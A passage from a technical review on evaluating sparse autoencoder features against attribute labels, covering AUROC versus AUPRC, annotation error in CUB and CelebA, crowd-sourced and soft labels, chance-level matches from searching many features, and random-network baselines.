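Their main result puts the two scores in the same form. Draw a cut-off $c$ at random from the feature's values on inputs with the attribute. Let $f(c)$ be the false positive rate at that cut-off and $r(c)$ the share of all inputs above it. For features without ties,

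$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[f(c)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(c)}{r(c)}\right].$$

Dividing by $r(c)$ gives more weight to false alarms at high cut-offs, where few inputs remain. For example, if five photographs are ranked from highest to lowest feature value and only the second and fourth show striped wings, AUROC and AUPRC are both 0.50. Swapping the first two photographs corrects one error, as does swapping the third and fourth, and either swap raises AUROC to 0.67. However, AUPRC rises to 0.75 with the first swap and only to 0.58 with the second.

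McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on where errors matter, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the scores will be used, or when misses are worse than false alarms. AUPRC suits cases where people will act only on the top of the ranking and false alarms have serious consequences, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules to test.

They also show that AUPRC can favour groups in which the attribute is common. If striped wings are common among sparrows and very rare among gulls, then under their theorem's conditions the single correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly involve two sparrows. Choosing features by AUPRC could therefore produce a detector of striped sparrows. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1% in two groups, selecting by AUPRC widened the performance gap between the groups, while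 selecting by AUROC improved performance in both. Results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The theorem also assumes that scores are accurate probabilities for the group with the rare attribute. SAE features are not, so the theorem warns of a possible bias in choosing them by AUPRC but does not prove that it occurs.

Others have since taken both sides. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds to call AUROC misleading, and criticises AUPRC for mixing a model's ability to tell cases apart with assumptions about how serious different errors are. A post on Blopig, a blog by protein researchers, accepts that AUPRC is biased when used to optimise a model but still considers it good for evaluating one. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects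 its models by AUPRC because screening uses the top of the ranked list. McDermott's team would probably disagree, since they recommend AUROC for early screening. The heart study does agree with Richardson's group that AUPRC can't be compared across datasets with different prevalences.

McDermott's argument weakens the case for using AUPRC by default, but it doesn't make AUROC a good choice for sparse features. People name an SAE feature by what activates it, so errors among its top-ranked examples matter most.

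Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise for such cases, a *partial AUROC* that covers only false positive rates up to a limit, usually 0.1. It is rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. Feature A scores 0.76 on this measure and feature B scores 0.59, so A now ranks higher. The measure does not depend on prevalence, but the limit should depend on how rare the attribute is. With 50 striped wings among 1,000 photographs, a false positive rate of 0.1 means 95 false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would mean about 100 false alarms for every input with the attribute.

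### Matching the score to the question

Choosing a label for a feature involves comparing attributes of very different prevalence. AUROC tends to favour labels that are too narrow, and precision favours labels that are too broad. Correlation has the best evidence for this purpose, including on birds, where it matched or beat AUROC. Its values can look discouraging, though, because correlation between two binary variables is a conservative measure, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) points out. For example, if four of ten inputs are positive and a feature fires on two of those four and nothing else, its correlation is only 0.61.

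When several features are candidates for the same attribute, prevalence is the same for all of them, so its effect on F1 or AUPRC does not distort the comparison. The choice of score then depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra hit. F1, AUPRC and correlation are suited to naming a feature, while AUROC is suited to a first filter whose results will be checked.

Rare attributes also make small differences in AUROC unreliable. With only 50 striped wings, the gap of 0.06 between A and B is about 1.5 times its standard error, if the two features err independently. The gap in F1 is about five times its standard error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a bound on the error of AUROC proportional to $1/\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)n}$ for $n$ inputs. Getting the same bound at a prevalence of 0.1%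 as at 50% would take about 250 times as many images. They suggest switching to another score when an attribute is rare, but a score that converges quickly can still be a poor measure of the match. Plain accuracy had the smallest errors in their simulations, even though a feature that never fires scores high on it when the attribute is rare.

When researchers compare two sets of features on the same images and attributes, prevalence affects both sets equally, so F1 and correlation are safe to use. If one SAE was scored on CUB and another on COCO, a difference in F1 may reflect only how common the attributes are, and a difference in AUROC may reflect how easy it is to rule out images without the attribute. For on/off features, publishing the recall, false positive rate and prevalence for each match lets readers compute every score discussed here and recompute it for any other prevalence.

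## Uncertain and mistaken labels

Recall, the false positive rate and prevalence are only as accurate as the labels used to compute them. If a feature fires on a striped wing that the annotator overlooked, it counts as a false positive. Annotators also have to guess about parts of a bird they can barely see, and some datasets record how sure they were. How researchers handle these uncertain labels can change an alignment score a lot.

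### How workers labelled CUB

Each attribute label in CUB comes from a single crowdworker. Koh and colleagues note that the workers were not bird experts and that many options are similar. For the same species, some workers might mark the belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) lists the four certainty codes workers used: 1 for "not visible", 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for "definitely".

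The codes contain less information than they seem to. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that a worker gave one code to a whole group of attributes. Someone who hesitated between a red and a rufous belly would therefore have given "blue belly" the same code, even if they had ruled it out at once. CUB also doesn't record which worker made which label, so researchers can't identify careless workers and discount their labels.

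### Six ways to handle doubtful labels

Let $s_{ij}$ be the credit that a pair of photographs, $i$ and $j$, contributes to AUROC. It is 1 if the feature is higher on $i$ than on $j$, one half if they tie, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest option is to ignore the codes, so that a hidden wing marked "absent" counts as a wing without stripes. This is right if "striped wing" means that stripes are visible in the picture, but wrong if it describes the bird itself. A model that recognises the species may represent the stripes even when a branch covers them, and each time a feature fires for that reason, it would count as a false alarm.

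Dropping the photographs with hidden wings avoids this problem, but it assumes that the feature would do equally well on birds in other poses. It also changes the prevalence of striped wings. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 100 are marked as showing striped wings and another 300 have hidden wings. The prevalence is 10% if hidden wings count as not striped, and 14% if those photographs are dropped. If a feature fires on 60 photographs with striped wings, 20 with visible plain wings and 30 with hidden wings, dropping the hidden ones raises its F1 from 0.57 to 0.67.

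A stricter filter keeps only labels with a code of 3 or 4, or only those with a 4. Anyone who uses this filter assumes that workers are right more often when they feel confident, and that the photographs they felt confident about are typical of the rest.

One can also keep the doubtful labels but count them less. If each code has a weight $w$, each pair can count in proportion to the product of its two weights:

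$$\text{AUROC}_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N} w_i w_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N} w_i w_j},$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the photographs marked as having and lacking the attribute. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give the four codes weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 and 1, although they use them in a training loss and not in AUROC. The weakness of this approach is that a doubtful label counts for less but is never treated as possibly wrong. A guess that the wing is striped still counts as a striped wing.

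Soft labels do allow for mistakes. Each photograph gets a probability $p_i$ that the attribute is present, and it appears on both sides of the comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} p_i (1-p_j)\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \ne j} p_i (1-p_j)}.$$

If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary AUROC. Otherwise, even the best possible feature scores below 1. For example, with four photographs whose probabilities are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, a feature that ranks them in this order scores 0.975. The formula also assumes that the feature carries no information about the attribute beyond what the probabilities contain. If the feature correctly distinguishes photographs that confused the annotator, its soft score will be too low.

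The last option is Koh's majority vote within each species, which assumes that birds of one species look alike.

To see how much the choice can matter, take five photographs and one feature:

| Photograph | Feature value | Label | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Striped wing | Definitely |
| B | 0 | Striped wing | Guessing |
| C | 1.5 | No striped wing | Not visible |
| D | 0 | No striped wing | Definitely |
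| E | 0 | No striped wing | Probably |

Leaving out the species vote, which needs many photographs of each species, the options give these scores:

| Treatment of doubtful labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ignore the codes | 0.67 |
| Drop photograph C | 0.75 |
| Keep only "probably" and "definitely" | 1.00 |
| Weight pairs, with the weights above | 0.85 |
| Soft labels of 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.2 | 0.74 |

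The differences would shrink with thousands of photographs but would not disappear. The weighted and soft versions are simple constructions, not standard measures, so anyone who uses them should include the formula.

### What label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that a share $a$ of the photographs marked as having the attribute really lack it, and that a share $b$ of those marked as lacking it really have it. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the feature, so that its values on the striped wings that workers missed are like its values on those they caught, and likewise for plain wings. Let $A$ be the true AUROC. If we draw one photograph from each marked group, there are four possibilities:

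| Truth | Probability | Expected $s_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| Both labels are wrong | $ab$ | $1-A$ |
| Both photographs have the attribute | $(1-a)b$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ |
| Neither photograph has it | $a(1-b)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ |

Multiplying, adding the four rows and subtracting one half leaves

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-a-b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

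With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, a true AUROC of 0.90 reads as 0.80, and a perfect feature reads as 0.875.

For a given attribute, $a$ and $b$ are the same for all features, so errors of this kind don't change which feature is truly best. But they shrink the gaps between features, so the wrong one is more likely to rank first by chance. The errors affect comparisons between attributes more. If the best feature for "striped wing" scores 0.80 and the best for "red belly" scores 0.90, the model may represent both equally well, and the workers may have found red bellies easier to see.

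Correlation shrinks in a similar way. If $\pi_m$ is the marked prevalence and $\pi$ the true one, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{\pi_m(1-\pi_m)}{\pi(1-\pi)}}\; r.$$

If annotators label 100 of 1,000 photographs "striped wing", and 20% of the positive labels and 5% of the negative labels are wrong, then 80 of the 100 really show a striped wing, and so do 45 of the other 900. The annotators have therefore missed more than a third of the 125 photographs with striped wings. A feature's measured correlation with the attribute falls to 68% of its true value, and a feature that fired on exactly those 125 photographs would have an F1 of only 0.71.

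### How many labels are wrong

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* estimates both error rates for photographs of faces. Two people first labelled 1,000 random CelebA images independently. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about eyeglasses on just three images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. But they disagreed about pointy noses on 490 images and about high cheekbones on 512, which is about as often as if they had chosen these labels by tossing coins.

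For the 12 attributes with good agreement, two people then checked at least 500 images with each original label and settled their disagreements. The table shows some of the error rates they found, and the AUROC the formula gives for each when the true AUROC is 0.95.

| Attribute | Wrong among marked positives ($a$) | Wrong among marked negatives ($b$) | 0.95 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.93 |
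| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 0.85 |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 0.77 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 0.75 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 0.69 |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 0.67 |

(The paper's abstract has the two rates for "mouth slightly open" the other way round, but AUROC depends only on their sum.)

Some of these apparent errors are differences in definition. For example, there is no agreed length at which stubble becomes a goatee. The auditors also looked at cropped faces, while the original labellers may have seen whole photographs, in which more necklaces are visible. A study that scores features on uncropped images should therefore not use the necklace figures.

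Consistent labels can also be hard to interpret. The same paper found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same picture of a face with different edits. The original labels for "high cheekbones" differed on only 343 pairs, or 7%, even though the two new annotators agreed no better than chance. The labelling company may have followed an unpublished rule. A feature could match that rule well without matching what other people mean by high cheekbones.

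### When errors depend on the feature

The formula can be badly wrong if annotators tend to mislabel images on which the feature's values are also unusual. This is likely for attributes that are a matter of degree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, 2025) trained classifiers on CelebA's labels and found that, for such attributes, the boundary between present and absent often runs through a dense part of the data. Many faces are therefore borderline, and a small difference in judgement changes their label.

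Suppose noses vary evenly in pointiness from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as pointy. A feature measures pointiness perfectly, while annotators label noses between 0.4 and 0.6 at random, with equal odds, and label all others correctly. A tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, so the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.90. The measured value would be 0.98, because the random labels only matter when both noses in a pair are borderline, which happens in 4% of pairs. Using the formula to correct 0.98 would give a true AUROC of 1.10, which is impossible and shows that the errors weren't independent.

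Mistakes that the model shares with the annotators are more dangerous because they inflate the score. In the 1,000 photographs, where 100 wings are marked as striped and 125 really are, a feature might fire on exactly the 100 marked ones because the model and the annotators both mistake shadows for stripes and overlook faint stripes. The measured AUROC would then be 1, but the true AUROC would be 0.81.

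### Voting within a species

A CUB species has about 59 photographs on average, so a few careless labels can't outvote the rest. But majority voting erases real differences between males and females and between young and old birds, as Koh's team acknowledge. It can also remove an attribute that every bird of a species has, if workers could see it in fewer than half of the photographs. To reduce this problem, Baugh and colleagues leave out "absent" labels marked "not visible" before counting the votes.

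Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the original ones for the 112 attributes that Koh's team kept. The labels agreed on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only labels coded "definitely" raised agreement to about 84% but left only 55% of the pairs. In about 65% of the conflicts, the worker had marked an attribute that the vote removed, and in the rest, the vote added one that the worker had not marked. The researchers blame the conflicts on hidden parts, variation within species and plain mistakes, such as tail attributes marked on a photograph that shows only a head. Because restricting the labels to "definitely" raised agreement so little, they conclude that the mismatch is structural and does not come from unsure workers.

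Much of the 82% agreement could be due to chance. Two unrelated columns of labels would agree on 82% of photographs if each had a prevalence of 10%, and on 68% if each had a prevalence of 20%. The 112 attributes are probably more common than 10% on average, since Koh's team removed the rarest ones, so the agreement is probably better than chance, but it is hard to tell how much better from a raw percentage. Another possible explanation for the small gain from "definitely" labels is that workers can be confident and wrong, for example about where red ends and rufous begins.

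The choice between image labels and species labels has a large effect on AUROC. Saralajew's team trained models to predict the 112 attributes and scored each on the kind of label it had learned from. A concept bottleneck model had an average AUROC of 0.64 with image labels and 0.89 with species labels. A variant called a concept embedding model had 0.67 and 0.90. If independent errors in the scoring labels were the only cause of the variant's gap, $a + b$ would have to be about 0.59. But training on noisy image labels probably also made the models worse, and species labels are easier to predict because any cue to the species is enough.

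Voting ties labels to species, as two experiments with classifiers that took only attribute labels as input show. The best classifier that Saralajew's team trained identified the species correctly in 37.5% of photographs using image labels, while even a simple decision tree in Baugh's experiments was right for every photograph using voted labels. A feature that scores well on voted labels may therefore have little to do with what is visible in each photograph.

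### Asking people for probabilities

To turn CUB's codes into soft labels, researchers have to choose a probability for "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several when they used the labels to correct a bird classifier's attribute predictions, and the choice sometimes changed its accuracy dramatically. The labels also depend on how researchers divide the doubt among the options in a group. Suppose "probably" means 70% and a worker marked one of the 15 belly colours as present. Applying the same doubt to every option gives each of the other 14 colours a probability of 30%, so the expected number of belly colours is 4.9. Giving the remaining 30% to one or two similar colours would make more sense, but the codes don't record which ones the worker had in mind.

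Collins's team therefore collected probabilities directly. For their dataset, CUB-S, 89 people each described two birds from CUB's test set across all 28 groups of attributes, which produced 4,984 annotations. Participants selected the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each.

Participants tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suspect that people saved effort by leaving out unlikely options and rounding up likely ones. They measured these errors against the average of the original CUB labels for each species, which they don't consider definitive, so some "errors" may be correct observations about an individual bird. In the soft AUROC formula, overconfident answers make soft labels behave more like ordinary ones, even when the answers are wrong.

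CUB-S is also too small to score a large dictionary of features. It covers at most 178 photographs, so an attribute with a prevalence of 10% would have about 18 positives. The team chose about half of the photographs because their classifiers had misclassified them, so the sample is not typical.

### Asking several people

Another way to handle uncertainty is to collect several labels for each image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier worked on NeuronEval, asked nine Mechanical Turk workers to check each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard". Measured against ImageNet's own labels, the workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

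At that error rate, a single rater's vote is nearly useless for a rare attribute, because false positives far outnumber true positives. The table assumes a prevalence of 5%, a true AUROC of 0.90, and raters who each mislabel 13% of images, independently of the feature and of one another.

| An image counts as positive if | $a$ | $b$ | 0.90 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 74% | 0.8% | 0.60 |
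| At least two of three say yes | 48% | 0.3% | 0.71 |
| All three say yes | 6% | 1.8% | 0.87 |

A unanimous vote works best here, even though it misses a third of the real positives. At 50% prevalence, a majority vote would do better, with a reading of 0.86 compared with 0.80 for the unanimous vote. Real raters may not err independently, since an image that confuses one person will often confuse another. Extra votes then help less.

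Oikarinen's team also combined votes with Bayes' rule, which takes the rarity of the attribute into account. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, each with error rate $\eta$, and the probability before any votes is $\pi$, then

$$p = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

With $\pi = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.13$, two yes votes out of two give a probability of 0.31, and three out of three give 0.75. A plain average of the votes would give 1 in both cases.

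The team tested two versions of this rule for estimating the correlation between a neuron and a concept. One starts every image at 1%, and the other starts from an estimate by SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The SigLIP version matched the accuracy of the other methods at about a fifth of the cost, while the fixed 1% version did about as well as a majority vote. With two raters for each of 90 images, the estimated correlation was off by about 16% of its true value with the fixed start and 12% with SigLIP. Each neuron-description pair cost $0.72.

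These figures also depend on which images the raters saw. The team showed them more of the images likely to affect the correlation and corrected for this in the calculation, which cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. They estimate that their comparison of 1,000 pairs would have cost $108,000 instead of $720 without this step and the SigLIP start.

However, labels that start from a model's estimate partly reflect that model's mistakes. In the comparison of 1,000 pairs, the SigLIP version gave higher average correlations than the fixed start for all five description methods. The best-scoring method had learned its descriptions from SigLIP, but it also scored best with the fixed start, so the result seems sound. But many of the SAEs in this field decompose CLIP, a similar kind of model. If CLIP and SigLIP both misclassify shadows as stripes, labels based partly on SigLIP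 will make the SAE look better than it is.

### The dispute over filtering

The argument for filtering is that a score should count only photographs for which someone knows the right answer. The CelebA audit applied this idea to few images. When the team corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open", they added a third value, "information not visible", for cases such as a microphone in front of the mouth. They used it for 797 of the 202,599 images and discarded another 166 as unusable. By contrast, Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to sound certain when they are not may be worse than recording imperfectly calibrated doubts.

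Filtering removes much more data on CUB, where keeping only "definitely" labels discards 45% of the pairs. If it removed positives at the same rate, a striped-wing attribute with 50 positives would keep about 27, and the random variation in its AUROC would grow by about a third. Wing and tail attributes would lose more than others, because workers often could not see those parts. Attributes that were already rare could have too few positives left to score.

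Filtering also removes hard photographs. If a feature's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88 after filtering, fewer labels may be wrong, or the remaining birds may be large, sharp and seen from the side. To find out which, researchers could have several careful annotators relabel a sample of the discarded photographs, then score the feature against the new labels. A high score would suggest that the original labels were wrong, and a low score that the feature does poorly on hard photographs.

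Dropping labels for hidden parts is easy to defend when the attribute is supposed to describe the bird. The audit by Saralajew's team gives little reason to also drop every label not marked "definitely", since this discards nearly half the data and raises agreement by only two percentage points. Filtering is even less necessary when comparing two features on the same attribute, because independent errors shrink both scores by the same factor.

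### What to report

Researchers who use CUB should state whether their labels describe images or species and how they handled each certainty code. They should also report how many positives and negatives remain for each attribute, since an average over 312 attributes can include some with only a handful of positives without showing it. Computing the main results under two rules, such as with and without hidden parts, takes little extra work and shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice. Researchers who collect new labels should publish every individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater, so that others can estimate how often each rater makes mistakes.

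Estimating the error rates directly would also help. Two people could relabel 100 marked positives and 100 marked negatives for an attribute and settle their disagreements, as in the CelebA audit. If a fifth of the marked positives are wrong, the estimate from a sample of 100 will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true rate. The study could then print the score of a perfect feature, $1 - (a+b)/2$, next to each AUROC, with a warning that this formula assumes independent errors. For "goatee" in CelebA, a perfect feature would score only 0.71.

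## How much alignment arises by chance

Label errors lower the score of a good feature. Searching for the best feature raises the reported score, because the highest of several thousand scores will be well above chance even if none of the features is related to the attribute. A reported match for "striped wing" therefore means little until we know the highest score the same search would find among unrelated features.

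### The best of many useless features

When 50 of 1,000 photographs show striped wings, the AUROC of an unrelated feature with no tied values has a standard deviation of 0.042, according to the formula from the Mann–Whitney test. A single unrelated feature will therefore rarely score above 0.60. But the highest of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 4,096 unrelated features scores about 0.65. The table gives this chance level for other cases, all with 1,000 photographs.

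| Photographs with the attribute | Standard deviation | Best of 128 | Best of 4,096 | Best of 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Chance scores depend much more on an attribute's number of positive examples than on the dictionary size. An average over many attributes can therefore look good partly because the rarest ones score high by chance.

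Ties make AUROC vary less. If a share $z$ of the values are zero and few of the others tie, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1-z^3}$. For a feature that fires on 1% of photographs, the standard deviation falls from 0.042 to 0.007. Sparse features can still appear to match an attribute by chance. Suppose that each of 4,096 features fires on ten random photographs. The feature that best matches striped wings will usually fire on four photographs that show them, which gives it an AUROC of only 0.54 but a precision of 0.40, eight times the prevalence. Someone looking at its ten photographs could easily mistake it for a striped-wing feature.

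Correlated features lower the chance level, since two features that fire on the same photographs count as one attempt at matching an attribute. The effect is modest, because if 4,096 features behaved like 128 independent ones, the best would still score 0.61 by chance.

Correlated photographs raise the chance level, and the effect can be much larger, for example on CUB, which has many photographs of each species. Take an attribute that the majority vote assigns to 20 of its 200 species, and a feature whose value depends only on the species. The score then compares 20 species with the other 180, so its standard deviation is about 0.07, whereas the formula gives 0.009 if we count photographs. The best of 4,096 such features would score about 0.74 by chance. Real features also vary within a species, so the true chance level on CUB is probably between 0.74 and the level we get by counting photographs.

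### Separating the choice from the score

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another. If we split the 1,000 photographs in half, the best of 4,096 useless features scores about 0.71 on the first half, which has only 25 striped wings, but averages 0.50 on the second. Splitting the data makes both the choice and the score noisier, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision.

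The neutrino study, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, has enough data to avoid this problem. It divides a million simulated events from the IceCube detector in Antarctica into five sets, using one set of 70,000 events to find candidate features by AUROC and another of 60,000 to test them. Most of the 1,024 features in its SAE match none of the physical properties tested.

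Splitting CUB by species, with all photographs of a species in the same half, prevents a chance match from repeating in both halves. A random split of the photographs puts the same species in both halves, so a feature that fires on a few species that happen to have striped wings will match that attribute in each half.

Another remedy is to shuffle the labels, which breaks any link between the features and the attribute but leaves the features and the attribute's prevalence unchanged. One does this perhaps 1,000 times, repeating the whole search and recording the best score after each shuffle. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffled searches reach the score from the real labels, the match has a p-value of about 0.02. This method accounts for ties and correlated features without any formula. With species-level labels, one should shuffle whole species, for the same reason as before.

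A quicker method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false match at 5%. For 4,096 features and 50 positives, this raises the AUROC needed from 0.57 to 0.68. Comparing these features with 312 attributes of the same prevalence raises it to about 0.72. The correction is too strict when features are correlated. It is too lenient for CUB if one counts photographs instead of species.

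A p-value doesn't show how good a match is, so a confidence interval is also necessary. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, give an example of how wide the interval can be. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on a model that controls a robot arm. A vision-language model wrote a description of what the robot was doing when a feature became active, such as carrying a can to a basket. A judge model then read only the description and predicted which new video clips would activate the feature.

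Across 12 feature-task pairs, the average AUROC was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.87. With about 24 clips per pair, the interval for a single description was roughly ±0.2, so Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses. The formula for an unrelated feature gives a similar ±0.24 if half of the clips are positive.

They also gave the judge shuffled descriptions, which were written for other features, and these scored an AUROC of 0.58. This is a better baseline than 0.5 because many clips from the same task show similar movements. One description scored 0.97, but the shuffled one scored 0.92 on the same clips, so the original description was accurate without being specific to its feature. The average advantage over shuffled descriptions was 0.17. Its interval ran from 0.10 to 0.24 when they resampled only the clips, but from −0.01 to 0.35 when they resampled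 the pairs too. The second interval is the relevant one for predicting how well the method would work on other features.

### Random directions can carry real information

Testing on new data or shuffling the labels reveals matches that arose by chance in the sample. But a random direction can also be truly related to an attribute, and that relationship will persist on new data.

Suppose that activations vary equally in 768 dimensions and that striped wings shift them by four standard deviations along one direction. A feature along that direction would have an AUROC of nearly 1. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it, which gives an AUROC of 0.64 that holds up on new photographs. If the activations vary in only 50 dimensions, the closest random direction has a similarity of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.91. A feature can therefore score well on new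 data because the model represents the attribute, even if the SAE hasn't learned to isolate it.

Different baselines separate these possibilities:

| Baseline | What it leaves in place | What a higher score than the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and SAE | Some feature is related to the attribute |
| Untrained SAE | The trained model | Training the SAE helped |
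| SAE on a model with random weights | The images or text, and SAE training | Training the model helped |

Korznikov and colleagues test how much training helps SAEs by keeping either the decoder or the encoder random. In another version, both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the accuracy of single-feature probes on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. All the SAEs are BatchTopK. Where the team tried two ways of drawing the random values, the table gives the better result.

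| | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Random decoder | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At layer 19, fully trained SAEs score 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the baselines, so Korznikov's team's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong there. Across all the models and layers they tested, full training was significantly better on this measure in 21 of 30 comparisons, even with only three runs each. The features in the baseline whose decoder stays near its random start could also learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other chosen direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results do show that most of the gap between guessing and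 a trained SAE's score can be closed with little or no learning of the features' directions.

Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging because the true features were known. They built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If real SAEs behave similarly, their matches for rare attributes deserve the most suspicion. Rare attributes also have the highest chance scores.

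Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then tried to recognise the text that activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC of these descriptions was similar for trained and random weights. The AUROC fell to near chance only when they replaced each word's representation with new noise at every occurrence.

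The features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find that word. In the chess and Othello models, however, coverage was much higher with trained weights than with random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain this difference, because a useful concept in a board game need not be rare in the way most words are. In images, an attribute such as "yellow" may be closer to a word than to a chess position. If so, a feature in a random network could match it well, so a high score would not show that the model had learned anything about birds.

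### Which measures detect training

Klotz and colleagues tested interpretability measures against such baselines. On CUB and COCO, they compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. A useful measure should score the trained SAEs clearly higher.

The matching score, which is the average F1 of each attribute's matched features, passed the test on both datasets, both with single features and with groups of up to three. The perturbation score, which measures whether the matched features respond when an edit adds or removes the attribute, also passed in each case. The perturbation score fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations.

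They also tested three measures from earlier work:

- The *Feature Monosemanticity Score* (FMS) trains a predictor to relate features to labelled attributes. It told the trained SAEs apart on COCO but not on CUB.
- The *MonoSemanticity score* (MS) needs no attribute labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. It hardly changed between conditions on either dataset.
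- *Centered kernel nearest neighbor alignment* (CKNNA) measures whether images that are close together in the model's activations are still close together in the SAE's features. It fell for random activations, but it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The CKNNA result is unsurprising because random projections tend to preserve distances. An SAE can preserve each image's neighbours without having any interpretable features. The MS result is less conclusive because Klotz's team averaged MS, which was designed for individual features, over the whole SAE. A trained SAE could contain some excellent features along with many that lower the average.

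Raw matching scores also aren't comparable between SAEs that pass the test, because the score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, on both datasets and for both CLIP and DINOv2. After Klotz and colleagues subtracted this baseline, larger dictionaries did not always score better. On CUB with CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 256 features, BatchTopK at 512 and TopK at 2,048. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs also reconstructed test images worse as their dictionaries grew, which suggests that they overfitted CUB's small training set.

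Features in the untrained SAE should fire about as often as those in the trained one, because F1 depends on how often a feature fires. If 10% of photographs have an attribute, an unrelated feature has an F1 of about 0.14 if it fires on 25% of all photographs, and about 0.02 if it fires on 1%.

Subtraction also ignores how much room there is for improvement. One could instead report the share of the distance between the baseline and a linear probe that the SAE covers:

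$$\frac{\text{SAE score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{probe score} - \text{baseline score}}.$$

In the board-game study by Karvonen's team, coverage was slightly higher for Othello than for chess. The order reverses with random-weight models as the baseline, because the features close 0.43 of the gap between baseline and probe for chess but only 0.35 for Othello. This share becomes unstable if the probe barely beats the baseline, so it is best to publish the feature, probe and baseline scores with it.

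### PCA, ICA and linear probes

Random directions are a weak baseline, since PCA and ICA also find directions without labels and take much less compute to train than a large SAE. Individual neurons can be a weak baseline too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the individual coordinates of a language model's residual stream, the activations passed from layer to layer, were no more interpretable than random directions.

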